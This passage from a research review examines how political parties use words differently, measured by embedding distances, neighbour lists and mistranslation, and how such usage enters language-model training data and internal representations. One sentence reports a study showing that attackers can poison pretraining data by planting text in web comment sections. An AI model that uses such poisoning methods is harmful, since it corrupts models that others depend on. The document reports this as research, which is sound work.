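These checks go roughly from cheapest to most expensive. A researcher should choose the words and the cut-offs before looking at the results.

1. Test the code on known answers. Look up the nearest neighbours of ordinary words such as "love" and "doctor", and check the raw scores before rescaling them. Then swap two words in a copy of the text, as Enggaard and colleagues did, and confirm that the program finds the swap.

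2. Balance the samples. Draw the same amount of text from each party, with the same mix of years and comment lengths, and calculate the distances again. This discards data, so it is best to repeat it with several random draws. Equal corpora can still contain very unequal counts of a word like "illegal", which needs an equal number of occurrences from each side.

3. Repeat the training with different seeds. Ten runs on the same text give a rough idea of the spread, which belongs beside every distance or ranking. They don't show what would happen with different text, so some of the runs should also use a random resample of the documents.

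4. Split each party's text into random halves and compare them, as Robinette and colleagues did for nearest-neighbour lists. They count the overlap between parties as low only if it is below the overlap within both parties. Their baseline is probably cautious, because each half has only half as much text as the full party model, so the halves should agree less than two full-sized samples would. Hung warns more generally that equal halves are a poor guide to the noise between groups of unequal size.

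5. Compare each word with others of similar frequency. For every election term and year, Robinette and colleagues find the 100 shared words closest to it in frequency and calculate the term's percentile among them. A term at the 50th percentile is no further apart than a typical word that is equally common. The match should use the word's count in each party as well as its total, for the reason "illegal" showed. Percentiles also can't detect a change that affects all words equally, since the comparison words move too.

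6. Shuffle the party labels. This is the same kind of permutation test that Liu and colleagues ran on "shovel". Reassign whole users or newsletters at random to two groups of the original sizes, then repeat the whole analysis, including training. Shuffling single sentences would put one person's habits in both groups.

Subtracting the average distance in the shuffled data from the real distance gives a rough measure of the excess over noise. In Hung's simulations, when there was no real difference, the test wrongly found one about 5% of the time, as expected at a 5% cut-off. It detected a small shift only 25% of the time and a shift twice as large 83% of the time, so a failure to find a difference doesn't prove that two groups are the same.

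7. Ask people from both parties to read passages without knowing who wrote them. Take 100 passages from each side that contain the word, and remove names, links and other clues to the source. Readers then compare pairs of passages and record whether the word differs in meaning, topic or attitude, and whether either writer is denying or quoting something. Some pairs should come from the same party, as in Karjus and Cuskley's test, to show how much usage varies within a side.

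Readers can also guess which party each passage came from. With 200 passages split evenly between the parties, random guessing would usually get between 43% and 57% right. A higher score wouldn't prove that the parties use the word differently, because readers may identify the party from the passage's subject. It helps to have readers from both parties, since people may take their own side's use of the word as its plain meaning and notice only the other side's as unusual.

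### What shuffled labels would add to the Reddit trend study

Yitzchak and colleagues found that 119 of their 850 political words moved further apart between left-leaning and right-leaning forums over 11 periods from 2008 to 2023, while only 5 moved closer. They write that their analyses hold up despite the tenfold difference in corpus size, but they don't report a test with shuffled labels.

Chance doesn't explain the result. About 690 words occurred often enough to test, and if none had a real trend, a 5% significance cut-off would produce about 17 words with rising distances and 17 with falling ones. But the distances all come from the same collections of text, so a single fault could push most of them in the same direction. When the researchers grouped the words by meaning, 36 of the 37 groups had upward slopes. Widespread polarisation would produce this pattern, but so could a change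 in the amount of text.

The amount of text could have biased the distances up or down. The left-leaning corpus grew from about 38,000 words for 2008 to 2011 combined to 1.3 million in 2022. If more text mainly reduced sampling noise, it would have lowered the distances, and the true increase would be larger than the measured one. But word2vec starts with small random vectors and adjusts them slightly each time a word occurs. With very little text, many vectors can move mainly in one common direction and end up similar. Distances would then start too small and grow with the corpus, even if usage stayed the same.

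The party tags could also contribute, because they add some distance of their own when tagged words occur near each other. That distance could grow if political words came to appear closer together in the forums.

Comment length is a less likely cause. The average text shrank from 19 or 20 words in 2012 to about 17 in 2022 in both communities, and the vectors depend on only the two words on each side of a word.

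A label shuffle would measure the combined effects of corpus size and tagging. In each period, the researchers would keep the real numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning comments but assign the labels at random. They would then tag the political words again, retrain the vectors and run the same trend test. A hundred rounds would require 1,100 training runs, most of them on fairly small corpora.

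If the shuffled rounds typically produced about 17 rising words, corpus size and tagging could hardly explain 119, but if they produced 80 or 100, most of the trend would be an artefact. The researchers could also subtract the average shuffled distance from the real one in each period and test whether the excess still rises.

Shuffling whole users would be better still, but the dataset contains no user IDs, so someone would first have to look them up through the comment IDs.

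Because there is ten times as much right-leaning text as left-leaning text, both groups would be about 91% right-leaning after shuffling. The noise floor would therefore mainly reflect how much right-leaning writers differ among themselves, and it would be too low if left-leaning writers vary more. The researchers could check whether the two communities have different floors by taking equally small random samples from each, splitting each sample in half and comparing the distances between the halves.

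Researchers could also shuffle the dates, as Dubossarsky and colleagues did. Each comment would keep its party but move to a random period, with the size of every period unchanged. Usage would then have no real trend, so any rise in distance would have to come from the method. Because the central claim is about change over time, this tests it more directly than shuffling party labels.

Even a trend that passed both tests could reflect topics, because the forums may increasingly discuss different events. After correcting for length, Liu and Shu found the opposite trend in r/AskConservatives and r/AskALiberal, where comments by left-leaning and right-leaning users became more alike between 2019 and 2022. In r/AskConservatives, a classifier's score for telling the two sides apart fell from 0.69 to 0.57, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Liu and Shu measured whole comments in forums where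 the two sides talk to each other, so both studies could be right about the text they examined.

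## Which political words differ most between the parties

The words with the highest sense separation between r/Republican and r/Democrats are, in order, "r", "biden", "comment", "democrats", "republican", "liberal", "gop", "left", "trump", "she", "he" and "conservative". Party labels and politicians' names dominate the full list that Enggaard and colleagues published, making up 16 of the first 25 words if ideological labels such as "liberal" count as party labels.

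"R" and "comment" are there because of Reddit. Every forum's name starts with "r/", and people in each forum write about the forum itself.

Policy words rank lower, with "greenhouse" 33rd, "gun" 41st, "climate" 45th and "illegal" 54th. The top 100 also includes "oxygen", "receipt" and "stack", which have no obvious connection with either party. Exact positions don't mean much, because sense separation is better at detecting a difference than at measuring its size.

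### Three measures, three lists

The other two measures give very different rankings. These are the first eight words on each list, leaving out emoji:

| Cosine distance | Mistranslated words, most frequent first | Sense separation |
|---|---|---|
| voluntary | republican | r |
| juvenile | democrats | biden |
| com | republicans | comment |
| gingrich | liberal | democrats |
| sheet | cruz | republican |
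| settlement | leftist | liberal |
| keystone | unfortunately | gop |
| newt | subreddit | left |

Only six words appear on more than one of the three top-25 lists, and none appears on all three. When the lists are extended to 100 words each, only "hunter" appears on all three. It can mean Joe Biden's son or someone who hunts, so even this overlap may come from ambiguity.

Whether party labels come first depends on how the words are ranked. Cosine distance favours rarer words, whereas Enggaard and colleagues sorted the mistranslated words by frequency, which puts common words such as "republican" at the top.

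### What the differences consist of

The use of "republican" differs mostly in hostility, appearing in discussion of candidates in r/Republican and with insults in r/Democrats. Politicians' names follow the same pattern. Enggaard and colleagues found "substantive", "pragmatic" and "enthusiasm" at one end of the politicians' average offset, and "filth", "bastard" and "rapist" at the other. Only the praise is typical campaign language, so the researchers think dislike of the other party is stronger than approval of one's own.

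"She" probably ranks tenth for the same reason. Insults cluster around "she" and "her" in r/Republican, and around "he" and "his" in r/Democrats. The forums differ most over "she" when it refers to the Democrats Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, Ilhan Omar and Stacey Abrams. The researchers suggest that this pattern appears because each forum insults the other party's politicians equally and more of the prominent Democrats are women. If so, it isn't evidence that Republicans are more hostile to women.

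Researchers interpret the difference in how the two forums use "juvenile" as a disagreement about policy. In r/Republican, the words characteristic of its use include "violent", "arrest" and "incarcerate", along with "black", "white" and "hispanic". In r/Democrats, they include "reform", "justice", "defender" and "bail". Posts in r/Republican seem to treat young offenders as a threat, while those in r/Democrats seem to focus on the system that deals with them.

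"Juvenile" can also mean childish, and its dialectogram includes "insulting", "disrespectful" and "ego". It ranks second by cosine distance, which often picks out ambiguous words, but isn't among the top 100 by sense separation. Part of the distance may reflect how often each forum calls someone childish. "Homelessness" is a clearer example of a policy difference because it has only one meaning. It is associated with neighbourhood crime in r/Republican and with a wider range of subjects in r/Democrats, including veterans and climate.

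Both forums use "suppression" in its ordinary dictionary sense, but they apply it to different problems. In r/Democrats it refers to the suppression of votes and appears with "legislature" and "gerrymandering". In r/Republican it refers to the censorship of speech and information. Two people could therefore agree that suppression threatens democracy without agreeing on any example of it. The word is in the top 100 for both sense separation and mistranslation, which makes it a stronger case than "juvenile".

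The forums' purposes may explain part of this difference. The stated purpose of r/Democrats is to get Democrats elected, while that of r/Republican is to discuss issues. Across all the dialectograms, "election", "voter", "seat" and "court" tend to fall on the r/Democrats side, and "immigration", "police", "spending" and "covid" on the r/Republican side. Campaigners would probably write more about voter suppression than members of a discussion forum would, whichever party they supported.

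The forums seem to differ over whether the evidence on vaccination is settled. In r/Republican, the word "vaccination" is associated with "science", "statistic", "proof" and "disprove", as if people were still debating the evidence. In r/Democrats, it is associated with policy and government, as if the remaining question were what to do. Enggaard and colleagues interpret the Republican pattern as scepticism, which is plausible, but someone defending vaccines would also write about proof.

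They see the same pattern in "greenhouse", but the evidence is weaker because one of the Republican associations is "effect", and "greenhouse effect" is a fixed phrase that people use whether or not they accept climate science.

### A second ranking from Reddit

Yitzchak and colleagues measured cosine distance for 850 political words in four partisan forums. The examples given earlier range from 0.143 for "wars" to 0.424 for "radicals". An earlier account of the research, Yitzchak's own master's project (2026), gives the ten largest distances:

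| Word | Distance |
|---|---:|
| corona | 0.488 |
| discord | 0.487 |
| lefty | 0.466 |
| appears | 0.445 |
| neocons | 0.442 |
| lefties | 0.440 |
| maxine | 0.433 |
| senile | 0.432 |
| radicals | 0.424 |
| vaccinations | 0.421 |

Some of these words plausibly differ for political reasons. "Lefty" and "neocons" are labels for opponents, and "maxine" is presumably the Democratic congresswoman Maxine Waters. The result for "vaccinations" supports the other Reddit study's result for "vaccination", although the two datasets cover some of the same forums and years.

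"Appears" is harder to explain, because it is an ordinary verb but has a larger distance than "radicals", "lockdown" and "reparations". "Discord" may be on the list because it is also the name of a chat service that online communities use. Yitzchak and colleagues don't compare their distances with a noise floor, so it is unclear how much of the 0.367 distance for "lockdown" reflects politics. The neighbour lists, which contain words about government restrictions for one side and public health for the other, are better evidence that the communities discuss lockdowns differently.

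"Democrats", "republicans" and "conservative" were all among the 850 words, but none made the top ten. This is consistent with how cosine distance tends to rank rarer words higher, and it doesn't contradict the finding that party labels rank high on sense separation.

Over time, the parties' uses of 119 of the 850 words moved further apart, and their uses of 5 moved closer. "Secular", "ideological", "invasion" and "bigot" had some of the strongest upward trends in distance. The distance for "secular" rose from 0.303 in 2008–2017 to 0.377 in 2018–2023. In the later period, its Republican neighbours were mostly words for belief and unbelief, such as "theistic" and "irreligious", while its Democratic neighbours included the names of religions and religious groups, such as "catholicism" and "protestants".

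The score for "poverty" rose only from 0.157 to 0.171. The later Republican neighbours include "fatherlessness" and "singlemotherhood", and the later Democratic ones include "inequality" and "socioeconomic". "Fatherlessness" and "inequality" were already on their respective parties' lists in the earlier period, so the communities' different associations with poverty seem to be mostly old.

Yitzchak and colleagues also sorted 563 of the words into 37 groups by meaning. Distance rose significantly in eight groups, including political ideologies, guns, crime, and LGBTQ+ and gender issues, and fell significantly in none. A group of insults such as "idiot" and "garbage" had no significant trend. Hostility may still have changed, because both communities can use "idiot" in similar sentences about different people.

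All these trends still need the test with shuffled dates or party labels.

### Election words in Congress

Robinette and colleagues tracked 16 election terms in congressional newsletters from 2010 to 2025 and compared each with 100 equally frequent words. The parties differed no more in their use of most of these terms than in their use of the comparison words. The party gap for "election" never rose above the 50th percentile.

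"Certification" changed most, from an average of the 18th percentile in its first three years to the 72nd in its last three. The dispute over certifying the 2020 presidential result is an obvious possible cause, but the researchers don't list the word's neighbours, so the cause isn't established.

The rise for "certification" is the largest among 16 terms, but it could be due to chance. If every term's percentile were a random number between 0 and 100 each year, at least one term would rise by 54 points or more about 14% of the time. The result is therefore suggestive but not strong. "Illegal" rose by 44 points, but Democrats use it too rarely for its vector to be reliable. "Integrity" rose by only 14 points and "fraud" by 7.

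The things described as "rigged" and "stolen" changed over time. In 2017, members of both parties wrote about a rigged system, economy or tax code, and in 2021 Republicans wrote about a rigged impeachment. Before 2021, "stolen" reached the minimum of five uses per party only in 2012, when it described things like passports and Social Security numbers.

The neighbour lists look far more partisan than the distances. Some examples:

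| Word and year | Democratic neighbours | Republican neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| voter, 2020 | registration, suppression, intimidation | fraud, registration, identification, tampering |
| ballot, 2021 | prepaid, postage, postmarked, box | harvesting, signature verification, identification |
| integrity, 2021 | partisan gerrymandering, special interests, clean elections | laws, electoral process, safe secure elections |
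| election, 2024 | early voting open, polling places open | interference, eligible citizens, every legal |
| integrity, 2024 | ethical standards, safeguarding, democratic process | public confidence, eligible citizens, ace act |
| voter, 2024 | every eligible | purge, states remove noncitizens, requires proof citizenship |

(The ACE Act was a bill that would, among other things, have cut some election funding for places that let noncitizens vote.)

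Robinette and colleagues contrast a Republican focus on keeping out illegitimate ballots with a Democratic focus on giving eligible voters access. The lists support the Republican half of this contrast better than the Democratic half. In Republican newsletters from 2024, words about citizenship appear near "voter", "election" and "integrity". On the Democratic side, words about access appear near "voter" and "election", but the neighbours of "integrity" are about gerrymandering, special interests and ethics.

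Democrats may well think of voting access when they write about election integrity, but the vector for "integrity" is weak evidence of this because it also reflects other uses of the word, such as the integrity of public officials.

By 2021, "election integrity" had become close to a fixed label for Republicans. The phrase accounted for 64% of Republican uses of "integrity", against 17% of Democratic uses. The word vectors are harder to interpret than these counts but show the same pattern. Republican "integrity" had a cosine similarity of 0.90 with "election" and 0.78 with "elections", compared with 0.68 and 0.67 for Democrats.

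### Whether to believe the distances or the neighbours

Election vocabulary seems fairly ordinary when measured by distance, but the neighbour lists suggest that the parties are describing different things. Both measures come from the same vectors, but Robinette and colleagues judged them against different baselines. They compared each term's distance with the distances of other words, and the overlap between the parties' neighbour lists with the overlap between lists from random halves of one party's newsletters.

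Both results could therefore be correct. If Democrats and Republicans write about different subjects throughout their newsletters, most words, including election terms, would have different neighbours in each party. The neighbour lists for election terms would then differ by more than sampling alone could explain, but the distances would still be typical.

Calculating the overlap for the same 100 equally frequent words would settle this. If "election" shared fewer neighbours across the parties than those words did, its neighbour lists would reflect something specific to elections. If not, the lack of overlap would be real but typical of words that frequent. Robinette and colleagues don't report that comparison.

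Short lists also make differences look larger than they are. Two lists of ten words that share one word have a Jaccard similarity of 1/19, or about 0.05. "Registration" was a neighbour of "voter" for both parties in 14 of the 16 years, which is a substantial overlap, but it counts as only one shared word in each of those years. On Reddit, the two lists for "wars" had little in common despite the word's small distance.

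Comparing a word with equally frequent words is more reliable than the lists for judging whether it is unusually partisan. The lists are better at suggesting what the difference might be, especially when a theme recurs across years or related words, as citizenship does in the Republican lists. But all the lists for one party and year come from one trained model, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement between separate studies.

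Neither measure shows which party's usage changed. The average year-to-year change was 0.53 for Democrats and 0.52 for Republicans. Some of that change comes from training a new model each year, and the researchers didn't subtract this effect.

### Mistranslations between news audiences

KhudaBukhsh and colleagues found that in YouTube comments from 2020, 90.2% of common words on the CNN side translated to themselves on the Fox News side. Many of the other 9.8%, about 490 of the 5,000 words tested, are not political. In a random sample of 100 mistranslated pairs, 23 were near-synonyms and 3 were spelling errors.

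The best-known pair is "kkk" (the Ku Klux Klan) and "blm" (Black Lives Matter). People on the CNN side called the Ku Klux Klan a hate group or terrorists, and people on the Fox side said the same of Black Lives Matter. The pair reflects the same accusation made against different groups, and doesn't mean that the two audiences understand "kkk" differently.

When the two communities' embedding spaces are aligned, "democrats" in one matches "republicans" in the other. Comments on CNN videos call Republicans traitors in nearly the same sentences that comments on Fox videos use about Democrats. "Republican" and "democrat" also match each other across the two Reddit forums. The studies used different websites, vector training methods and alignment words, so this reversal is one of the best-supported results in the field.

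Other pairs are closer to different names for the same thing. "Protests" translates to "riots", and "progressives" to "socialists". When KhudaBukhsh and colleagues translated three-word phrases, "black lives matter" became "all lives matter".

The pair "mask" and "muzzle" comes from a comparison of two conservative audiences, Fox News and One America News Network (OANN), so it doesn't show a difference between the parties. It is also weak evidence of any difference, because OANN had far fewer comments and the researchers cut the other collections to match. With the smaller collections, the share of CNN words that translated to themselves on the Fox side fell from 90.2% to 61.1%. Between Fox and OANN the share was 52.7%, so nearly half the words did not translate to themselves.

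Comparing two audiences on the same side gives a baseline. From CNN to the liberal channel MSNBC, 5.8% of words mistranslated in 2020, or about 290 of 5,000. Only about 200 more mistranslated between CNN and Fox, and even this difference is not robust. In 2018, CNN's audience was slightly closer to Fox's than to MSNBC's. The same was true in 2020 when the researchers assigned each user to a single channel, which they think split liberal users between CNN and MSNBC. Individual pairs such as "democrats" and "republicans" are therefore more informative than the overall share of mistranslated words.

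### "Woke" and word counts on Twitter

*Evolving Linguistic Divergence in Socio-Political Polarities*, Karjus and Cuskley's short early account of their Twitter study, gives "woke" as an example of diverging meaning. The word can refer to "wokeness" or to waking up. As with "vet", people on both sides may use both meanings, but in different proportions. The early account doesn't include a human check.

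"Woke" is also among the 100 most frequent mistranslated words on Reddit. Enggaard and colleagues reduced verbs to their dictionary forms, which should turn "woke up" into "wake up". Confusion between the verb and the political term therefore probably explains less of the Reddit result, which may reflect a real difference in how the forums use the political term.

In their fuller study, Karjus and Cuskley found that the list of most divergent words changed slightly when they changed the training settings, which is a reason to be careful with any single ranking. They chose the settings that made the average word most similar to itself across the two sides, assuming that people on both sides still speak the same language.

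They also counted words, which gives another ranking. "Communist" was 17.4 times as common in right-leaning tweets as in left-leaning ones, "liberal" 11 times and "border" 7.3 times. The words and symbols most typical of the left were mostly not political. The "sparkles" emoji was 13.8 times as common there, and "vibe" 4 times.

Small groups of users can strongly influence these figures. For example, only 416 of the 10,986 users wrote "communist". Uneven counts like this also make distances less reliable, as with "illegal" in the newsletters.

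*r/LinguisticPolarization* (McGonigle, 2025), a Princeton thesis, separated differences in vocabulary from differences in meaning in r/democrats and r/Republican, using text from 2019 and 2023. Comparing single years avoids pooling text from different periods. The public abstract mentions polarising issues and political figures but no specific words, so we can't yet tell whether the results agree with the other Reddit rankings.

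### The main results and their checks

| Word | Corpus | Measure | Result | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| republican | r/Republican and r/Democrats | Sense separation; mistranslation | 5th; becomes "democrat" | Same reversal in YouTube comments |
| she | r/Republican and r/Democrats | Sense separation | 10th | "Her" shows a similar difference |
| juvenile | r/Republican and r/Democrats | Cosine distance | 2nd | None; not in the top 100 by sense separation |
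| suppression | r/Republican and r/Democrats | Sense separation; mistranslation | Top 100 on both | Two measures agree |
| vaccination | r/Republican and r/Democrats | Mistranslation | Top 100 | Large distance for "vaccinations" in the four-forum study |
| radicals | Four Reddit forums | Cosine distance | 0.424 | Neighbour lists differ; no noise floor |
| lockdown | Four Reddit forums | Cosine distance | 0.367 | Neighbour lists differ; no noise floor |
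| reparations | Four Reddit forums | Cosine distance | 0.353 | Neighbour lists differ; no noise floor |
| wars | Four Reddit forums | Cosine distance | 0.143 | Both lists concern foreign wars; no noise floor |
| secular | Four Reddit forums | Cosine distance over time | 0.303 to 0.377 | Significant trend; no shuffled labels or dates |
| certification | Congressional newsletters | Percentile among equally frequent words | 18th to 72nd | Matched for frequency; no repeat with other seeds |
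| integrity | Congressional newsletters | Share of uses in "election integrity", 2021 | Republicans 64%, Democrats 17% | A direct count, so it doesn't depend on vectors |
| kkk | YouTube, CNN to Fox News | Mistranslation | blm | Equal amounts of text; matching example comments |
| mask | YouTube, Fox News to OANN | Mistranslation | muzzle | Equal amounts of text, but very little of it |
| woke | Twitter | Word embeddings | "Wokeness" or waking up | None in the early account |

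## What language models learn from partisan usage

A language model trained on both parties' writing encounters "election integrity" in both of its uses. This can bias an answer only if the training text contains many examples of each use, the model learns them as separate patterns, and it defaults to one when a prompt leaves the meaning open. That default must also persist through the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Researchers have shown that the training text is divided and that later training changes what models write, but they know much less about how a model selects one meaning over the other.

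### Both usages are in the training text

Many models learn from filtered versions of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) examined one version, FineWeb. They scored websites from −1 to +1 by whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared their links on Twitter, and called sites hyperpartisan if they scored at least 0.5 in either direction. They sampled five million sentences each from left-leaning, right-leaning and balanced sites.

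"Transgender" appeared unusually often, compared with its use on balanced sites, in the same sentence as "people", "LGBTQ" and "rights" on left-leaning sites, and as "children", "women" and "school" on right-leaning ones. "Immigrant" appeared unusually often with "Republicans", "border" and "detention" on left-leaning sites, and with "illegal", "border" and "Trump" on right-leaning ones. As with the Reddit comparisons, some of these differences probably come from the topics the sites cover. The labels also describe a site's audience rather than its content. The most distinctive pairs on left-leaning sites include "grants" with "NIH" (the National Institutes of Health) and "student" with "Yale", so the group probably includes research and university sites.

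In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) counted political documents in the open training data of three model families. They sampled between 145,000 and 474,000 documents from each dataset and had two language models label them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
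|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dolma 3 | Main training of OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Last part of OLMo 3's main training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Main training of Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Main training of Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | Later training of OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 |
| Preferred and rejected answers | Later training of OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 |

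The labelling tended to misclassify left-leaning documents as neutral, so the real imbalance may be larger. The imbalance is toward the left, whereas most of the text in Yitzchak and colleagues' Reddit collection leaned right. An imbalance in a few forums is therefore weak evidence about a model's training text as a whole.

The mix may also be changing, because websites can ask AI companies' crawlers to stay away. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 18.5% of balanced sites blocked OpenAI's training crawler, compared with about 7% of hyperpartisan sites on either side. They used a separate set of ratings to classify news outlets, and found that 19.6% of left-leaning outlets blocked the crawler, compared with 4.1% of right-leaning ones. The hyperpartisan share of FineWeb's text rose from 27.7% to 31.0% between 2020 and 2025, though Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't claim that blocking caused the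 rise.

Reddit has shaped training data in several ways. OpenAI built the training set for GPT-2, its 2019 model, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, but left out Reddit's comments. The first version of Dolma, an open dataset from the Allen Institute for AI, included both posts and comments, which supplied about 89 billion of its roughly 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). In 2024 Reddit licensed its content to Google and later to OpenAI. These licences allow the companies to use the text, but outsiders can't determine from them how much of r/Republican or r/Democrats ends up in a model.

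Training data also includes discussion from other sites. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker could plant text in training data through public discussion sections on web pages. Ordinary partisan comments can presumably enter the same way.

### Models trained on one side's text

Early experiments trained a model on text from one side and looked at what changed. In *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) classified Twitter users as Democrats if they followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republican ones, and as Republicans if they followed at least two Republican politicians and no Democratic ones. They then continued training a separate copy of GPT-2 on each party's tweets, using about 4.76 million tweets per party.

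Each copy completed phrases such as "Joe Biden is the" 1,000 times, and a classifier scored the tone of the completions. The researchers used these scores to predict which party's members had rated each person or group higher in a national survey from April 2020, choosing the party whose copy wrote the warmer completions. Averaged over five runs, the predictions were correct for 97.33% of the 30 people and groups.

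That result is less impressive than it looks. Democrats gave the higher rating to 21 of the 30, so always guessing "Democrats" would have scored 70%. Scoring the tone of tweets that contained a given surname got 28 of the 30 right (93.33%), about one fewer than the trained models. Roughly two-thirds of the completions for the best prompt also appeared in the training tweets, so the models were often repeating text they had been trained on.

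A model trained on one party's language can still reproduce both favorable and hostile attitudes. After "Dr. Fauci is a", the most likely next word was "hero" in the Democratic copy, at 10.4%, and "liar" in the Republican copy, at 3.0%. But "hero" was also the third most likely word in the Republican copy, at 2.1%.

Feng, Park and colleagues (*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, 2023) built left, centre and right collections of both Reddit and news text, all six similar in size. They continued training GPT-2 and RoBERTa on each collection, then had the models respond to the 62 statements of the political compass test. The test gives a social score and an economic score, each from −10 (most left-wing or liberal) to 10 (most right-wing or conservative).

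Left-leaning Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03, but most shifts were much smaller. The average change in RoBERTa's social score was 1.60 for Reddit text and 0.64 for news text. Training for longer on more partisan text didn't push the scores to the extremes.

The choice of text also affected hate speech detection. Feng and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa for this task using the same labelled examples. The version that had learned from left-leaning Reddit text scored 89.8 on hate speech against Black people and 85.1 on hate speech against white people. The version that had learned from right-leaning Reddit text scored 88.0 and 86.9, respectively.

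These comparisons are good evidence that partisan text can change a model's answers, because the starting model and training settings stayed the same. They don't show which feature of the text was responsible. A model's answers could move left because it was trained on more left-wing opinions, without any change in how it represents a particular word.

### Whether one model keeps both usages

Chatbots learn from both sides' text. Jiang and colleagues also tested GPT-3 Curie, a general OpenAI model, without training it on party tweets. They put "As a Democrat, I think" or "As a Republican, I think" before each phrase. With the best wording, the tone of the model's completions matched the survey for 93.33% of the people and groups, compared with 83.33% for the other three wordings. A single model can therefore reproduce either party's attitudes when the prompt names the party. However, an attitude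 toward a person or group is different from the meaning of their name.

*Unsupervised Detection of Contextualized Embedding Bias with Application to Ideology* (Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze, 2022) came closer to testing individual words. The study used a standard BERT model and 1,000 political terms for each year from 2013 to 2019. For each term, it averaged BERT's vectors within each political subreddit, so "abortion" had a separate average for each subreddit.

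The researchers had no labels for the forums' politics, only a network linking forums that shared many users. Their method rotated the 768-number vectors and discarded dimensions that didn't help predict these links, leaving 6 to 19 dimensions depending on the year. The vectors for terms such as "lgbt" were spread widely across this smaller space, while those for "private server" stayed in a tight cluster.

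A simple classifier then used one term's short vector to predict whether the vector came from r/socialism or r/conservatives. Its accuracy on test data was 90% to 95% for 2013 to 2016, but only 62% for 2019. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that the main division on Reddit had shifted from left versus right to supporters versus opponents of Donald Trump. The full vectors still gave 84% accuracy in 2019, so BERT's vectors for the two forums still differed.

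This shows that the usage around a political term affects its contextual vector, but not that BERT has stored two senses of the term. A contextual vector also carries information from the rest of the sentence. If one forum discusses abortion in connection with court cases and the other in connection with medical care, the vectors will differ even if BERT stores only one meaning for the word.

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, studied a larger model, Meta's chat model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It processes text in 32 layers, each representing the text as lists of 4,096 numbers. Tam recorded these numbers for 190,491 tweets by members of Congress and, at each layer, trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the author's party from them.

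The probe finds a direction in the 4,096-dimensional space along which Republican tweets tend to score higher than Democratic ones. At layer 18, a randomly chosen Republican tweet scores higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one 94.5% of the time. When Tam asked the model for the author's party, it was right for only 64.4% of the tweets. The model's internal numbers therefore contained much more information about party than its answers showed.

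The direction also affected what the model wrote. Tam shifted the numbers left or right along it while the model completed 150 political prompts. The model completed "Medicare for All would" with a promise of more equitable care when the numbers were shifted left, and with "a nightmare for taxpayers" when they were shifted right. Other results were less consistent. For example, the model completed "Repealing Obamacare would" with arguments against repeal after both shifts.

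A direction that separates authors by party doesn't show that any word has two stored senses, because the probe could be using politicians' names, topics, party phrases such as "death tax", or even layout. In a follow-up, Tam examined one component that points slightly in the Republican direction. Its 20 most typical tweets covered many subjects but had numbered points and cited sources, and 18 of them came from Republicans.

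In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B guess the party of users on Reddit and Debate.org, a former debating site. They scored the guesses with F1, an accuracy measure on which random guessing would score 0.5 here. When they combined each Reddit user's comments, GPT-4o scored 0.829 on political subjects and 0.799 on all other subjects.

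The texts that GPT-4o classified with high confidence contained some words that only one party favoured and others that both used about equally, such as "abortion" and "minimum wage". Lee and colleagues conclude that the models use context as well as word frequency. This is plausible, but a model can use context without giving "minimum wage" two meanings, because a comment about the minimum wage often reveals whether its writer wants to raise it.

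### An experiment on stored senses

To test whether a model stores two senses of "election integrity", researchers would have to separate the phrase's meaning from the speaker's party. They could write some sentences in which the phrase means access for eligible voters and others in which it means keeping out illegitimate ballots, then attribute half of each set to Democrats and half to Republicans.

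The clue to the phrase's meaning would have to come before the phrase, because models such as Llama process text from left to right and later words can't affect the phrase's vector. The researchers would train a probe on these vectors and test it on sentences with completely different clues. Otherwise, the probe might only detect that "polling places" had appeared earlier.

A successful probe would show only that the information is present. To test whether the model uses it, the researchers would next take an ambiguous opening, such as "The bill would strengthen election integrity by", and shift the vector for "election integrity" along the direction the probe found. If the model can use both senses of the phrase, its completions should switch between, say, longer voting hours and stricter identity checks.

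Two controls would make the result convincing. First, the same push should leave the model's answers about gun control unchanged. Otherwise, it may just be making the model more Republican or Democratic in general. Second, the method should work on "settlement", which has two undisputed dictionary meanings. If it failed there, a negative result for "election integrity" would mean little.

### When the prompt leaves the meaning open

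Suppose a model has learned both senses, and a user asks about "election integrity laws" without any further clue. A language model learns to predict the next token, so the best prediction combines the two readings according to how likely each one is:

p(answer) = p(access) × p(answer given access) + p(security) × p(answer given security)

In an invented example, the phrase has the security meaning in 80% of comparable training sentences and the access meaning in 20%. A model that samples its answers in those proportions would follow the security reading about 80% of the time, while a model that always chose the more likely reading would follow it every time. A four-to-one imbalance in the training text could therefore become a nearly fixed default in the answers.

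A clue in the prompt changes the odds. If "polling places" is five times as common in sentences with the access meaning as in sentences with the security meaning, its presence lowers the odds of security to access from 4:1 to 4:5, which gives access a 56% probability. The default meaning matters most for short questions because they contain few clues.

This account is a hypothesis that follows from how models learn, but the studies described here don't vary the amount of each party's usage. A direct test would train several small models on the same text, changing only the proportion of "election integrity" sentences with each meaning, from 10% to 90%. If the amount of usage determines which meaning a model assumes by default, the models' answers to the same ambiguous questions should shift with that proportion.

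The relevant quantity is each side's share of the uses of a phrase, which can differ from its share of the whole collection. Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in the open datasets. But in the congressional newsletters, "election integrity" had become almost a fixed label among Republicans and not among Democrats. If the web has a similar pattern, a model could default to the Republican sense of the phrase even though most of its political training text leans left.

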